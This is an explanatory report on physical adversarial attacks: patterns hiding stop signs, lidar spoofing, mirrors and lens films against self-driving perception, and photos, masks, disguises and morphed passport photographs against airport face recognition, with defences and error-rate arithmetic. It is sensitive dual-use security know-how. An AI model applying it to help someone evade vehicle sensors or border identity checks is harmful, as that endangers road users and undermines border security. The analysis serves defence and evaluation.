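A wrong output from a car's camera model leads to a crash only if the driving software acts on it, nothing else corrects it in time, and somebody or something is in the way. For example, a car that runs a stop sign won't hit anyone if the junction is empty.

Driving software typically handles a stop sign in four steps. The detector checks every frame for the sign, often 20 times a second. A tracker links the detections from successive frames into one object, so missing the sign in a single frame doesn't matter. The planner changes the car's path to include a stop at the line, and the controller brakes to match the planned speeds.

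The tracker starts a track once the detector has found the sign in H frames in a row, and deletes it once the detector has missed the sign in R frames in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The table shows how long starting and deleting a track would each take on average at 20 frames a second if the detector's result in each frame were independent of the others.

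| Frames in which the attack hides the sign | Average time to start a track | Average time to lose an existing track |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 seconds | 98 seconds |
| 60% | 3.2 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 0.4 seconds |

The car approaches a sign for only a few seconds. An attack that hides the sign in 30% of frames would therefore have almost no effect, while one that hides it in 90% would usually keep the car from registering the sign. Real misses tend to cluster, so in practice the effect rises more gradually between those rates. Cars that store a sign's position until they have passed it, as three of the four in the roof tests did, would not lose track of the sign this way.

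### How much road a car needs to stop

The detection also has to come early enough. A car at speed v covers a distance of v × t during the delay t before the brakes act, and a further v²/(2a) while it slows down at a rate of a. Its stopping distance is

s = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) needs 25.3 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s², after a delay of half a second. It covers 7.8 metres during the delay and 17.5 metres while braking. The stopping distance is 19.6 metres at 30 mph and 14.5 metres at 25 mph. If a car travelling at 35 mph first detects the stop sign 20 metres before the line, it crosses the line at 19 mph. If it detects the sign at 10 metres, it has barely begun to brake and crosses at 33 mph.

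The roof study's memory-based metric, which gave the RP2 stop sign a score of only 6.6%, does not account for how early the car registers a sign. RP2 hid the sign from YOLO v2 in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but the detector mostly found it within 10 metres. A car travelling at 35 mph would almost certainly register the sign, but too late to stop at the line, and the metric would still count the attack as a failure. The 35 mph example is an illustrative calculation, not a result from Wang and colleagues.

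However, the car would have overrun a clean stop sign too, because this old detector, YOLO v2, also detected the clean sign too late. The 2023 study reports the same RP2 measurements alongside those for a clean sign, and YOLO v2 never detected either sign beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The pattern lowered the detection rate only within 10 metres, where a car at 35 mph is already too close to stop in time.

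### A stop sign in a driving simulator

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published hiding attacks would make a whole driving system run a stop sign. They printed full-size altered signs, put them up beside a road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. For each stretch of the approach, they used at least 400 frames to measure how often the detector found the sign. They then ran a simulated car through a virtual San Francisco and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and OpenPilot's speed controller.

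They measured the violation rate, the share of runs in which the car went past the stop line. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the best attack hid it in 71.2%, but the violation rate was zero in every case.

The attacks did not reliably hide the signs at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake. The detector YOLO v3 still found one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake. Hiding the sign at longer or shorter distances made no difference.

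Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work best over the distances at which a missed sign affects braking. The table shows in how many runs out of ten the car went past the line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0 | 10 |
| Jia's method on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0 | 4 |
| Jia's method on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0 | 10 |
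| Jia's method on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0 | 1 |
| Jia's method on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0 | 8 |
| Jia's method on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0 | 10 |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The single violation with YOLO v5 at 25 mph came only after a further adjustment to the pattern.

The YOLO v3 results show late detection better than RP2 did. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector found a clean sign in every frame, but the redesigned pattern hid it in 94% of them. Between 5 and 10 metres, the pattern never worked. With one memory segment for each five-metre range, the memory-based metric would give this attack a success rate of zero, because one of the rates it multiplies is zero. Yet the simulated car ran the stop sign in all ten runs at 30 mph. The metric measures whether the car ever registers the sign, which is the right test for a dashboard display, but a car that brakes by itself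 must register the sign early enough to stop.

How hard the car brakes also matters. At 35 mph, Jia's original pattern never caused a violation when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², the violation rate was 20% with Apollo's tracking rules and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. By the formula above, the gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from 28 to 44 metres, so the car has to detect the sign much earlier.

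The original patterns also did not fail in the same way when tested on pedestrians. In a second set of simulations, Wang and colleagues used an existing T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. The car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. They give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these collisions would have happened without the pattern.

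These are white-box results from a simulator, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect on a real driving system is unclear. They also deleted detections independently of one another, which may understate the danger, since a cluster of real misses is more likely to make the tracker drop the sign. The YOLO v2 results are also hard to reconcile. The first round lists no violations with clean signs at any speed, but the later comparison omits 30 and 35 mph, supposedly because it includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

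### A driver, a map or a second sensor

In a car with driver assistance, a person is supposed to correct such errors. Sato and colleagues used 2.5 seconds as an average reaction time in their work on lane patches, and a car at 35 mph travels 39 metres in that time. If the driver starts to react only when the car has failed to brake and is 25 metres from the line, the car will cross the line before the driver touches the pedal. Supervision helps if the driver is watching the road and recognises the stop sign without the car's help. A driver is quite likely to do so with a stickered sign, which people can still read, but less likely after coming to rely on the system.

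A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so it needs other sources of information, such as a detailed map. If the map contains a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when a sticker hides the sign from its camera. The car can also treat a stop sign as suspect if the map doesn't show it. But it can't dismiss a sign on that basis alone, because the map won't contain temporary signs at roadworks.

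Ordinary cars probably don't have this protection yet. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands with sign recognition and found only the camera mentioned for 12 of them. This is weak evidence, because manuals may leave out such details.

The other main protection is sensor fusion, which combines the results of different sensors. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. The resulting cloud of points records an object's shape and position but little of its colour. A sticker changes a surface's colour but hardly its shape, so it can fool a camera without affecting the lidar.

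Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera in 90% of frames and the lidar misses pedestrians in 5%. If the car reacts whenever either sensor detects somebody, and the errors are independent, it misses the pedestrian in only 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of frames. The same rule makes it easier to trick the car into braking for an object that isn't there, since fooling one sensor is enough. Requiring both sensors to agree makes that attack harder but makes hiding a pedestrian easier. Combining the sensors also helps less with traffic signs than with people, because lidar can detect a flat panel on a post but is poor at reading what is printed on it.

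Radar can trigger automatic emergency braking as a last resort, but *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. The paper adds that a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind.

### Attacks on several sensors at once

The 4.5% figure depends on the errors being independent, and an attacker can try to make both sensors fail together. Cao and colleagues did this by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera picture and the lidar points. With full access to the models, they computed new shapes for a traffic cone, a toy car and a bench, which made the objects look slightly damaged. When they inserted these objects into 100 recorded driving scenes, the camera and lidar models both missed them in at least 91% of cases. Random dents of about the same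 size worked in only 8%, so the effect came mainly from the specific shapes they computed.

They tested the idea in three further ways:

- A real vehicle with lidar drove around a printed cube. The lidar model found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. This test did not include the camera.
- On a miniature road, the altered cone escaped both sensors at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found an ordinary cone at 19 of them.
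- In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one every time.

The miniature test is limited evidence of danger on a real road, because its positions correspond to just 3 to 3.5 metres from the cone. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 9 metres to stop, so the printed cone would have to stay hidden from further away to cause a collision. Only the digital tests covered such distances. Cao and colleagues did not test a complete self-driving car on a road, and their target software dates from 2021 or earlier, so the 100 collisions are not an estimate of how often a driverless taxi would crash today.

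False lidar signals can also get past fusion. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that combining the two sensors filters out simple fakes, because lidar points in an empty part of the camera picture have nothing to match. But a camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance. If an attacker places false points along the line of sight to a real car, the points match the picture but put the car at the wrong distance. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that this method compromised six perception designs and that three specialised defences failed to detect it.

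Mirrors can create false lidar readings without any electronics. According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle security conference, Yahia, Alla and colleagues found that a mirror can make a phantom obstacle appear or a real one vanish by redirecting laser pulses. They traced these errors through a full vehicle running Autoware and found that the errors led to emergency braking. The false readings are hard to reject because they come from real reflections, and the researchers describe robust defences as an open problem.

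The review *SoK* argues more broadly from such work that attackers exploit the redundancy meant to make vehicles safe. Its own evidence is a proof-of-concept simulation that combines infrared light with false lidar signals. Fusion still makes an attack harder. A poster or sticker alone may be enough to fool a camera, whereas attacks on fused sensors need a specially shaped object, a mirror in the right place or equipment that can deceive a lidar.

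### Tampering with the sensor itself

An attacker who can reach the parked car can tamper with its sensors instead of changing the road. At the same conference, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich presented an attack that uses a film over the sensor to bend incoming light. The camera or lidar still produces a clear view, but of a slightly different direction. A 20-degree shift would make an object 20 metres straight ahead appear about 7 metres to one side, roughly two lane widths.

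The team tested the film in a laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. USENIX reports that the shift seriously disrupted lane detection and the lidar's estimate of the car's own movement, and could send the car into the opposite lane. Confidence scores for object detection barely fell, even though the system located objects in the wrong places. A check for low confidence scores alone would therefore miss the attack.

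Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that the attacker has to touch the sensor, but that both kinds of sensor can be reached from outside the car. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, study damage to the lens, which also travels with the car. Such tampering affects every frame in the same way, so a majority vote over frames can't remove it. But it is also easier to find, because it stays in place and an operator can inspect the sensors before each trip. The Munich team proposes that the car itself check for optical traces of the film and for contradictions in the scene, such as repeated images of a road running off at an angle while the car drives straight along its lane.

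### Defences with a guarantee

Most defences work against known attacks and may fail against new ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can succeed. Wang, Luo and colleagues mention two for object detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. ObjectSeeker relies on masking, which blanks out part of the picture before detection.

Suppose a stop sign is 12 columns of pixels wide. The software makes four copies of the picture and blanks out columns 1–6 in the first, 3–8 in the second, 5–10 in the third and 7–12 in the fourth. It runs the detector on the original and all four copies, and reports a stop sign if it finds one in any of them.

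If an attacker puts a patch over columns 4 to 8, the copy with columns 3 to 8 blanked out shows none of it and is identical to the same copy of a clean sign. If the detector can find the sign in that clean copy, it will also find the altered sign, whatever the patch looks like. Every patch up to five columns wide fits completely under at least one mask, so the developers can check the four copies of a clean sign in advance. If the detector finds the sign in all four, no single patch of up to five columns can hide it in that picture.

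The guarantee fails when a patch is six columns wide. A patch over columns 2 to 7 sticks out from under every mask, so each copy contains some of the pattern. The attack may still fail, but the proof no longer rules it out. Wider masks would cover larger patches but leave less of the sign for the detector to recognise. The proof also doesn't apply to a poster over the whole sign, because a mask large enough to cover the poster would hide the sign as well.

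The protection has two other drawbacks. The detector has to run five times instead of once, and at 35 mph, every tenth of a second of extra delay adds 1.6 metres to the stopping distance. The extra runs also make false alarms more likely. If each run had an independent 1% chance of reporting a stop sign that isn't there, the chance of at least one false report in five runs would be 4.9%. Appearing attacks become easier too, because they have more chances to succeed. Wang and colleagues recommend testing how certified defences affect a whole car, because a guarantee for one picture doesn't establish that the car will stop.

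### Training and checks over time

Adversarial training does not slow the finished model's processing of each frame, but it offers no such proof. Developers compute patterns that fool the model, add the altered pictures to the training data with the correct labels, and repeat this as the model improves. This makes the model harder to fool with similar patterns, though it may remain vulnerable to different ones. Cao and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that researchers had tested nearly all such defences on classifiers and digital attacks, not on detectors and physical objects.

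Recent evidence from printed signs is limited. The 2026 work on distilling vision-language models found a clear improvement from a related training method, but a quarter of the readings were still wrong, and the test used only one pattern, at close range.

Another defence checks whether a detected object behaves plausibly over time. A pedestrian who appears from nowhere, or a van that jumps two metres sideways between frames, is probably an error. This check can miss attacks whose errors develop smoothly. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern whose effect changes with the viewing angle. As the car moves, the estimated position of the camouflaged object drifts towards the car's path until the car brakes unnecessarily. A drift of five centimetres per frame, at 20 frames a second, looks like a vehicle changing lanes at one metre per second. The paper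 still lists sensor fusion and checks for consistency over time and with physics as possible defences. Its tests covered only a limited set of models and driving systems.

A car's memory for signs also changes how reliable a defence has to be. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding attacks has to work in only one memory segment, while a defence against appearing attacks has to work in all of them. If the car has to brake for the hidden sign, the defence must also succeed while the car still has room to stop.

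Some defences try to detect the attack. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes software that looks for signs of laser interference in camera and lidar data. It runs in real time on a compact computer and identified attacks with over 90% accuracy. The false alarm rate can't be worked out from accuracy alone, and it matters because cars spend nearly all their time on roads without an attacker. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of normal frames, a camera taking 20 frames a second would trigger a false alarm every five seconds on average. To avoid reacting to these, the car would have to wait for several alarms in a row, and at 35 mph it travels nearly 16 metres for every second it waits.

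## Can a photograph, a mask or patterned glasses fool an airport face gate?

A photograph or a mask can fool an airport's face recognition system if nothing checks that the face belongs to a live person. But unlike a driverless car, an airport camera usually has staff nearby and other checks before and after it. How much an impostor gains depends on what the system compares the face with. Airports use three main designs, which compare the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip, an identity document at security, or a gallery of everyone booked on the flight.

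### At the border: the photograph in the passport chip

An automated border gate checks that the passport is authentic, that the traveller's face matches the photograph in the passport's chip, and that the traveller may cross the border. Ortega del Campo, Conde and colleagues describe several layouts in *Face Recognition-based Presentation Attack Detection in a Two-step Segregated Automated Border Control*. Some systems do every check in a booth with two doors, while others check the passport and the face at a kiosk and then check the face again at a separate gate.

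An impostor needs someone else's genuine passport, and the database check must not flag it. If the gate accepts him, he enters the country under that person's name. An officer supervises the gates and takes over when a gate refuses a traveller, so someone who only avoids being recognised is sent to the officer.

According to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026), the EU's Entry/Exit System, which registers non-EU nationals on short stays, has been fully operational since 10 April 2026 at all the EU's external border crossing points except those of Cyprus and Ireland. On a traveller's first arrival, officials record passport details, a facial image and fingerprints (Wahl, *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*, 2026). Later crossings need only a quick verification. A copied face would not be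 enough wherever officers also compare the fingerprints.

The Brussels Times' *New EU border system replaces passport stamps with biometrics* (2026) reports more than 52 million registered entries and exits since October 2025. That total includes travellers whom an officer checked at a desk, so it doesn't show how many people used automatic gates. Agence Europe's *‘Entry/Exit system’ becomes fully operational in Schengen area* reports 24,000 refusals of entry by early April but doesn't break them down by reason, so we can't tell how many involved impostors.

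### At security: the identity document

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers before they reach the departure gates. TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology* describes a scanner that compares a live photograph of the traveller with the picture on their identity document. The scanner also helps the officer check whether the document is authentic, whether the traveller has a flight and what level of screening they need.

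An impostor who passes this check can travel under another name, and may get lighter screening than his own record would call for. He and his bags still go through physical screening. The officer is close enough to notice a phone held up to the camera, though perhaps not a good mask. Travellers can decline the photograph, and the officer then checks the document without face recognition. TSA does not photograph anyone under 18.

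TSA says "nearly 84" airports have these scanners and plans to expand to more than 400. Its page is undated, so the current number is probably higher. Liang (2026) reports in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* that TSA is also introducing biometric gates. Some lawmakers and civic groups have opposed the growing use of face recognition, and the government's watchdog has investigated TSA's use of it, according to Nextgov's *Biometrics are now a ‘bedrock’ of traveler identification, CBP official says* (2026).

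### On arrival and at boarding: the flight's gallery

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) instead searches for the traveller in a gallery of photographs. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), the official rule behind the programme, CBP uses the passenger list before a flight to collect photographs that the government already holds, such as those from passports, visas and earlier border checks. Software converts each photograph into a template. A camera at the airport then photographs the traveller, and the system searches for a match among the templates for that flight.

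CBP uses this system for all commercial flights arriving in the United States. The match brings up the traveller's record, so the officer no longer has to scan the passport and has more time for questions. Every booth has a fingerprint reader, and CBP still takes fingerprints from most foreign visitors the first time it encounters them. An arriving impostor therefore has to get past an officer as well as the camera.

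CBP relies mainly on airlines for departures. In October 2025 the system was running only at selected locations, and CBP expected to cover all commercial airports within three to five years. EB5 Insights' *CBP Expands Biometric Exit Controls* (2026) attributes the slow start to funding and operational problems. Since 26 December 2025 the rule has allowed CBP to photograph every foreign national who enters or leaves the country. American citizens can ask for a manual check.

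At boarding, an impostor needs to match only one passenger in the gallery, and it can be any of them, as in NIST's example of the stowaway. Some airlines accept the match instead of a boarding pass, so a successful impostor could board in another passenger's place. If the real passenger also turned up, the same person would appear to board twice, which should alert the airline's staff. An impostor could also create a false record that someone had left the country, which would hide that person's visa overstay.

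Avoiding a match at a departure gate attracts attention. When the system finds no match, airline staff check the passport by hand. CBP officers are not usually stationed at the gate, but the agency's enforcement team gets an alert on a mobile device.

TSA uses the same matching service for TSA PreCheck Touchless ID, which is open to members of its expedited screening programme who have added a passport to their airline profile. By spring 2026 it had reached more than 60 airports, according to The Points Guy's *TSA PreCheck Touchless ID is now live at more than 60 airports*. A TSA spokesperson quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *TSA's faster PreCheck lane is expanding to more airports* said that passengers show only their face and an officer waves them through. Since they don't hand over a document, security depends more on the face match than at an ordinary checkpoint.

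The Department of Homeland Security reports that CBP's system matches more than 98% of travellers, so fewer than 2 in 100 genuine travellers need a manual check. This figure does not measure how often the system would reject a photograph or a mask.

### A phone photograph at Schiphol

*Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos* (Roberts, 2019) describes tests by Kneron, an artificial intelligence company in San Diego. At a self-boarding terminal at Schiphol, the main airport of the Netherlands, Kneron's team fooled the sensor with a photograph on a phone screen. The team said it had used the same approach to enter railway stations in China, where passengers pay their fare by showing their face.

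Kneron also used high-quality three-dimensional masks to make purchases through the AliPay and WeChat payment systems in shops in Asia. These tests did not involve an airport. The company acknowledged that such fraud was unlikely to become widespread, because the masks came from specialist makers, but it thought criminals could use them against rich or famous people. It failed to fool some other systems, including Apple's iPhone X.

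The reported Schiphol test involved a product in use, so it is more relevant than most laboratory work, but there is little evidence for it. Kneron was developing its own face recognition and argued that its competitors were cutting corners, so it stood to gain from the result. Schiphol did not respond to Roberts's questions. Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics use grows in Beijing, Rome, San Fran, Tokyo and Delhi* repeats the claim from Roberts's article without adding evidence. Neither account gives the number of attempts, mentions whether staff were watching, or claims that anybody boarded a plane under a false name.

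If the account is accurate, that terminal either had no working check for a live face or had one that a phone screen could pass. It was a boarding terminal from 2019, so the result doesn't show whether border gates or Schiphol's current equipment could be fooled the same way.

### How a gate tells a face from a copy

Presentation attack detection looks for differences between a live face and a copy. A photograph is flat, so a depth sensor can recognise it, much as two cameras can recognise a road painted on a wall. Other methods measure skin texture or temperature, or check for blinking or blood vessels. Each method works better against some copies than others. A depth sensor, for example, helps less against a mask shaped like a face.

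The detector combines its measurements into a score, and the operator sets a threshold, just as for face matching. Two error rates describe the result:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one kind that the detector accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks.

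The international standard calls for a separate APCER for each kind of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. A detector that catches all 90 photographs in a test but misses all 10 masks has missed only 10% of the attacks overall, even though its APCER for masks is 100%.

A copy must also match the right person. If a photograph reaches the matching threshold 95% of the time and the detector misses 10% of such photographs, the attack succeeds in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of attempts, assuming the two results are independent. They may not be, since a better copy could be more likely both to match and to evade the detector. Repeated attempts would raise the attacker's chances, which is a good reason for an officer to take over after the first alarm.

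### The pilot at Madrid airport

In December 2016, Ortega del Campo and colleagues tested a detector at the border crossing in the international arrivals area of Madrid-Barajas airport. The system, a prototype from a European research project, had two stages. A kiosk compared the traveller with the passport photograph, and a gate then compared the traveller with the picture taken at the kiosk. The researchers used genuine passports and tried to impersonate their owners with six kinds of copy.

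The detector scored each presentation higher the more genuine the face looked. The table shows how the two errors at the kiosk changed with the threshold.

| Threshold | Attacks accepted as genuine | Genuine travellers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 76.1% | 0% |
| 70 | 32.6% | 0% |
| 80 | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| 90 | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| 95 | 2.2% | 100% |

The researchers recommended a threshold of 80 for the kiosk. Raising it to 90 would stop some more attacks but flag almost three-quarters of genuine travellers. For the gate, they recommended 95, where the detector accepted 20.7% of attacks and flagged 14.3% of genuine travellers.

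They also calculated an equal error rate for each kind of copy. This is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks it misses equals the share of genuine travellers it flags. The numbers in brackets are the attempts listed for each kind.

| Copy | Kiosk | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 20.0% (9) | 20.7% (4) |
| Flat mask | 3.3% (9) | 20.7% (5) |
| Video on a screen | 15.1% (5) | 17.1% (6) |
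| Three-dimensional mask | 0% (6) | 0% (6) |
| Printed blend of two faces | 0% (8) | 50.0% (7) |
| Photograph on a T-shirt | 25.8% (7) | 0% (2) |
| All copies | 12.1% | 21.1% |

The tests included too few attempts to rank the attacks. For instance, the detector separated all the three-dimensional masks from genuine faces, but it was tested on only six attempts at each stage. A detector that misses 39% of such masks would still catch six in a row about one time in 20, since 0.61⁶ is roughly 0.05. The T-shirt had the highest error rate at the kiosk but a rate of zero at the gate, where the researchers tried it only twice. Each rate also depends on its own threshold, but a working gate has to use one threshold for every kind of attack.

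The researchers showed the printed blend to the camera and left the genuine photograph in the passport. A blended passport photograph has a different purpose, which is to let two people travel on the same passport.

The overall difference between the kiosk and the gate is more informative because it rests on more attempts. Ortega del Campo and colleagues think the gate did worse because it compared travellers with the fresh picture from the kiosk rather than the older, lower-quality one in the passport. The copies were made from recent photographs of the passport owners, so they looked more like the kiosk picture. The researchers suggest that the gate should compare each traveller with both pictures.

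None of these attacks shows that an impostor could have entered Spain. The pilot did not yet use the detector as a control, and the researchers analysed its scores separately. The technology is also ten years old. The pilot still shows how quickly false alarms increase when an operator tries to stop the last few attacks.

### False alarms at a busy border

At the kiosk, the detector flagged 6.7% of genuine travellers, or one in 15. At the same rate, a border crossing that handles 5,000 genuine travellers a day would flag about 333 of them. If an officer needed two minutes to clear each one, this would take about 11 hours a day. If the matching system also failed to match 2% of travellers, officers would have up to 100 more manual checks a day.

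Real impostors are probably much rarer. If one traveller in 100,000 showed the camera a copy, there would be one attack every 20 days at this crossing. In that time the detector would produce about 6,670 false alarms and have an 83% chance of flagging the impostor, so officers would deal with about 8,000 false alarms for every impostor it caught.

If the false alarm rate fell to 1% and the detector still caught 83% of attacks, there would be 50 false alarms a day, or about 1,200 for each impostor caught. The Madrid detector would not still catch 83%, because lowering its threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more attacks through. Reducing both errors at once would require a better detector.

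Ortega del Campo and colleagues argue that security should come before convenience at a border, because an officer can quickly correct a false alarm. This is reasonable for a single alarm, but an officer who has cleared thousands of genuine travellers in a row may not look carefully at the next one, and the detector relies on the officer's judgement.

The 6.7% figure is very uncertain because it comes from one false alarm among 15 genuine presentations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well below 1% to about 30%. The example shows how such a rate would affect a busy border, but it doesn't predict how many alarms a modern gate would raise.

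### Glasses and masks with computed patterns

Researchers have also put computed patterns on things people wear. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that made research models either fail to recognise the wearer or mistake them for someone else.

Zolfi and colleagues later computed an evasion pattern for a face mask of the kind common during the pandemic, so that a camera would treat the wearer as an unknown person. They looked for one pattern that would work for many wearers, much as the altered stop signs were designed to work from many positions. Ben-Gurion University's *Researchers defeat facial recognition systems with universal face mask* describes a test that imitated a surveillance camera. The system identified only 3.34% of participants who wore the patterned mask, compared with at least 83.34% of those who wore other masks.

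Any mask hides half the face, but the system worked fairly well with ordinary masks, so most of the effect must have come from the pattern. The university's account doesn't include the number of participants, though the percentages would fit 1 and 25 people out of 30.

According to the university, the mask worked against several face recognition models, but Zolfi said the pattern depends on the model used to compute it. He and his colleagues suggested training models on pictures of people wearing such masks. Another option is to replace the masked part of each picture with an ordinary mask before the comparison, which would remove the pattern without requiring a new model.

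### Thirty-nine people in disguise

Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, asked how people could avoid face recognition without computing anything. Designers came up with 120 ideas, and the researchers made quick versions of 50 and tried them on themselves. Nineteen worked, and the team developed seven disguises from them: glasses, goggles, two hats and three patterned snoods, which are tubes of cloth worn around the neck and face.

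In the main test, 39 people walked towards a camera set up like the one at a control gate, first without a disguise and then with each disguise. Several freely available face recognition models searched a gallery of all 39 participants for each person. This was a laboratory test of evasion, with no passport, officer or airport equipment.

The researchers ran the analysis with models available at the end of 2022, then repeated it on the same videos with newer models in January 2024. The table covers the 22 white participants, the largest group, and gives the share that the best combination of software identified correctly. The glasses and hats had a part that could be switched on and off.

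| Disguise | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Glasses, switched off | 73% | 86% |
| Glasses, switched on | 59% | 73% |
| Hat with a light, switched on | 55% | 45% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% |

The snoods lost most of their effect in about a year. Petrelli and colleagues explain that the older models often failed to find a face, while the newer ones could identify a person from the few features still visible. A disguise that works today may fail after a software update.

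The table makes recognition look better than it would be in practice, because it uses the most successful software for each disguise, whereas a real camera would have to use the same software for everyone. When the researchers used one of the newer software combinations throughout, with the original gallery of 39 people, it identified 50% of the white participants wearing goggles and 62% of those wearing the snood with lines. After they added 3,000 strangers to the gallery, those rates fell to 24% and 20%, although the software still identified 95% of the undisguised white participants. A partly hidden face leaves fewer features to compare, and these are more likely to match someone else in a larger gallery. A flight's gallery of a few hundred passengers lies between the two sizes.

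The researchers classify nine of the other participants as brown and eight as black. The results for these groups are less certain because the groups were smaller. Among the eight black participants, one person changes the result by 12.5 percentage points. The best newer software identified at least eight of the nine brown participants in every disguise, but Petrelli and colleagues expect this rate to be lower in a larger group.

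Disguises can also affect people who aren't wearing them. The older software mistook white participants for one particular man from another group 55 times when they wore no disguise and about 950 times when they did. There were ten disguised variants for every undisguised one, so the average per variant rose only from 55 to about 95. If police were looking for that man, somebody else's disguise could wrongly suggest that he had been there.

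In the study, ordinary-looking glasses without a computed pattern had only a moderate effect, which suggests that the pattern mattered more than the glasses in Sharif's earlier tests. Petrelli and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about computed attacks in general, but add that tests with fixed cameras and perfect light don't capture how people move in front of a live camera.

### Why computed patterns suit airports badly

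An impostor at a passport gate has to resemble the passport holder closely enough to reach the system's match threshold, so a pattern that makes the system mistake him for a random stranger won't help. He would have to compute a pattern that works on a model he can't see, and he could hardly test it in advance because every failed attempt at the gate sends him to an officer. A copy of the passport holder's face avoids this problem because it needs no such pattern.

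Staff may also notice the accessory. Patterned frames and goggles stand out among travellers, and an officer can ask anyone to take them off. A face mask attracts less attention, but lowering it takes only a moment. The officer doesn't need to know about computed patterns or suspect an attack, because asking for a clear view of the face is a normal part of checking a passport.

Such patterns make more sense against cameras that search a crowd for wanted people, the situation Zolfi and colleagues imitated. People don't have to stop in front of these cameras, and anyone the system fails to recognise walks on. TSA states that it uses face recognition only to verify identity at the checkpoint, not for surveillance. A traveller whose face doesn't match there still has to satisfy the officer at the desk.

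## Can two people travel on one passport photograph?

Two people can share a passport if its photograph is a morph, a blend of their two faces. Each of them shows the gate their own live face rather than a mask, so presentation attack detection finds nothing. The passport also passes its authenticity check because a government office, deceived by the photograph, issued it and nobody has altered it since.

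*The Morphing Attack*, from the University of Reading, explains that the International Civil Aviation Organization calls the biometric tie between a document and its holder the "unique link". A morphed photograph ties one passport to two people. It may also end up in other systems, since galleries like the ones CBP builds for each flight draw on passport photographs.

### One image close to two faces

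In the toy system from the beginning, which uses three numbers per face, the passport holder has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the stranger has (0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose the passport contains a blend of their faces whose vector lies halfway between theirs, at about (0.349, 0.814, 0.465) after scaling to length one.

| Comparison | Score | Result at a threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Passport holder and stranger | 0.48 | No match |
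| Blend and passport holder | 0.86 | Match |
| Blend and stranger | 0.86 | Match |

If two people score s with each other, the vector halfway between theirs scores √((1 + s)/2) with each of them. Even if s is zero, both people score 0.71 and pass. Scores from real networks can differ from this formula, because a blend of two photographs may not produce a vector exactly halfway between the originals, and a live picture never matches a stored one perfectly.

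*Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from commercial software. The software's threshold for a match was 0.5, at which it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. Photographs of two people scored 0.03 against each other, but between 0.75 and 0.94 against a morph of both faces. This single example doesn't establish how often morphs succeed, but it does show that a low false match rate protects no better against morphs than against masks.

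A threshold above 0.86 would reject the toy blend, but it would also reject many genuine travellers whose faces have changed. Naser Damer of the German research institute Fraunhofer IGD makes this point in Biometric Update's *Fraunhofer develops a system to address face morphing attacks in border control*. A passport is valid for ten years, so the software has to accept some changes to the face.

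### The "magic passport"

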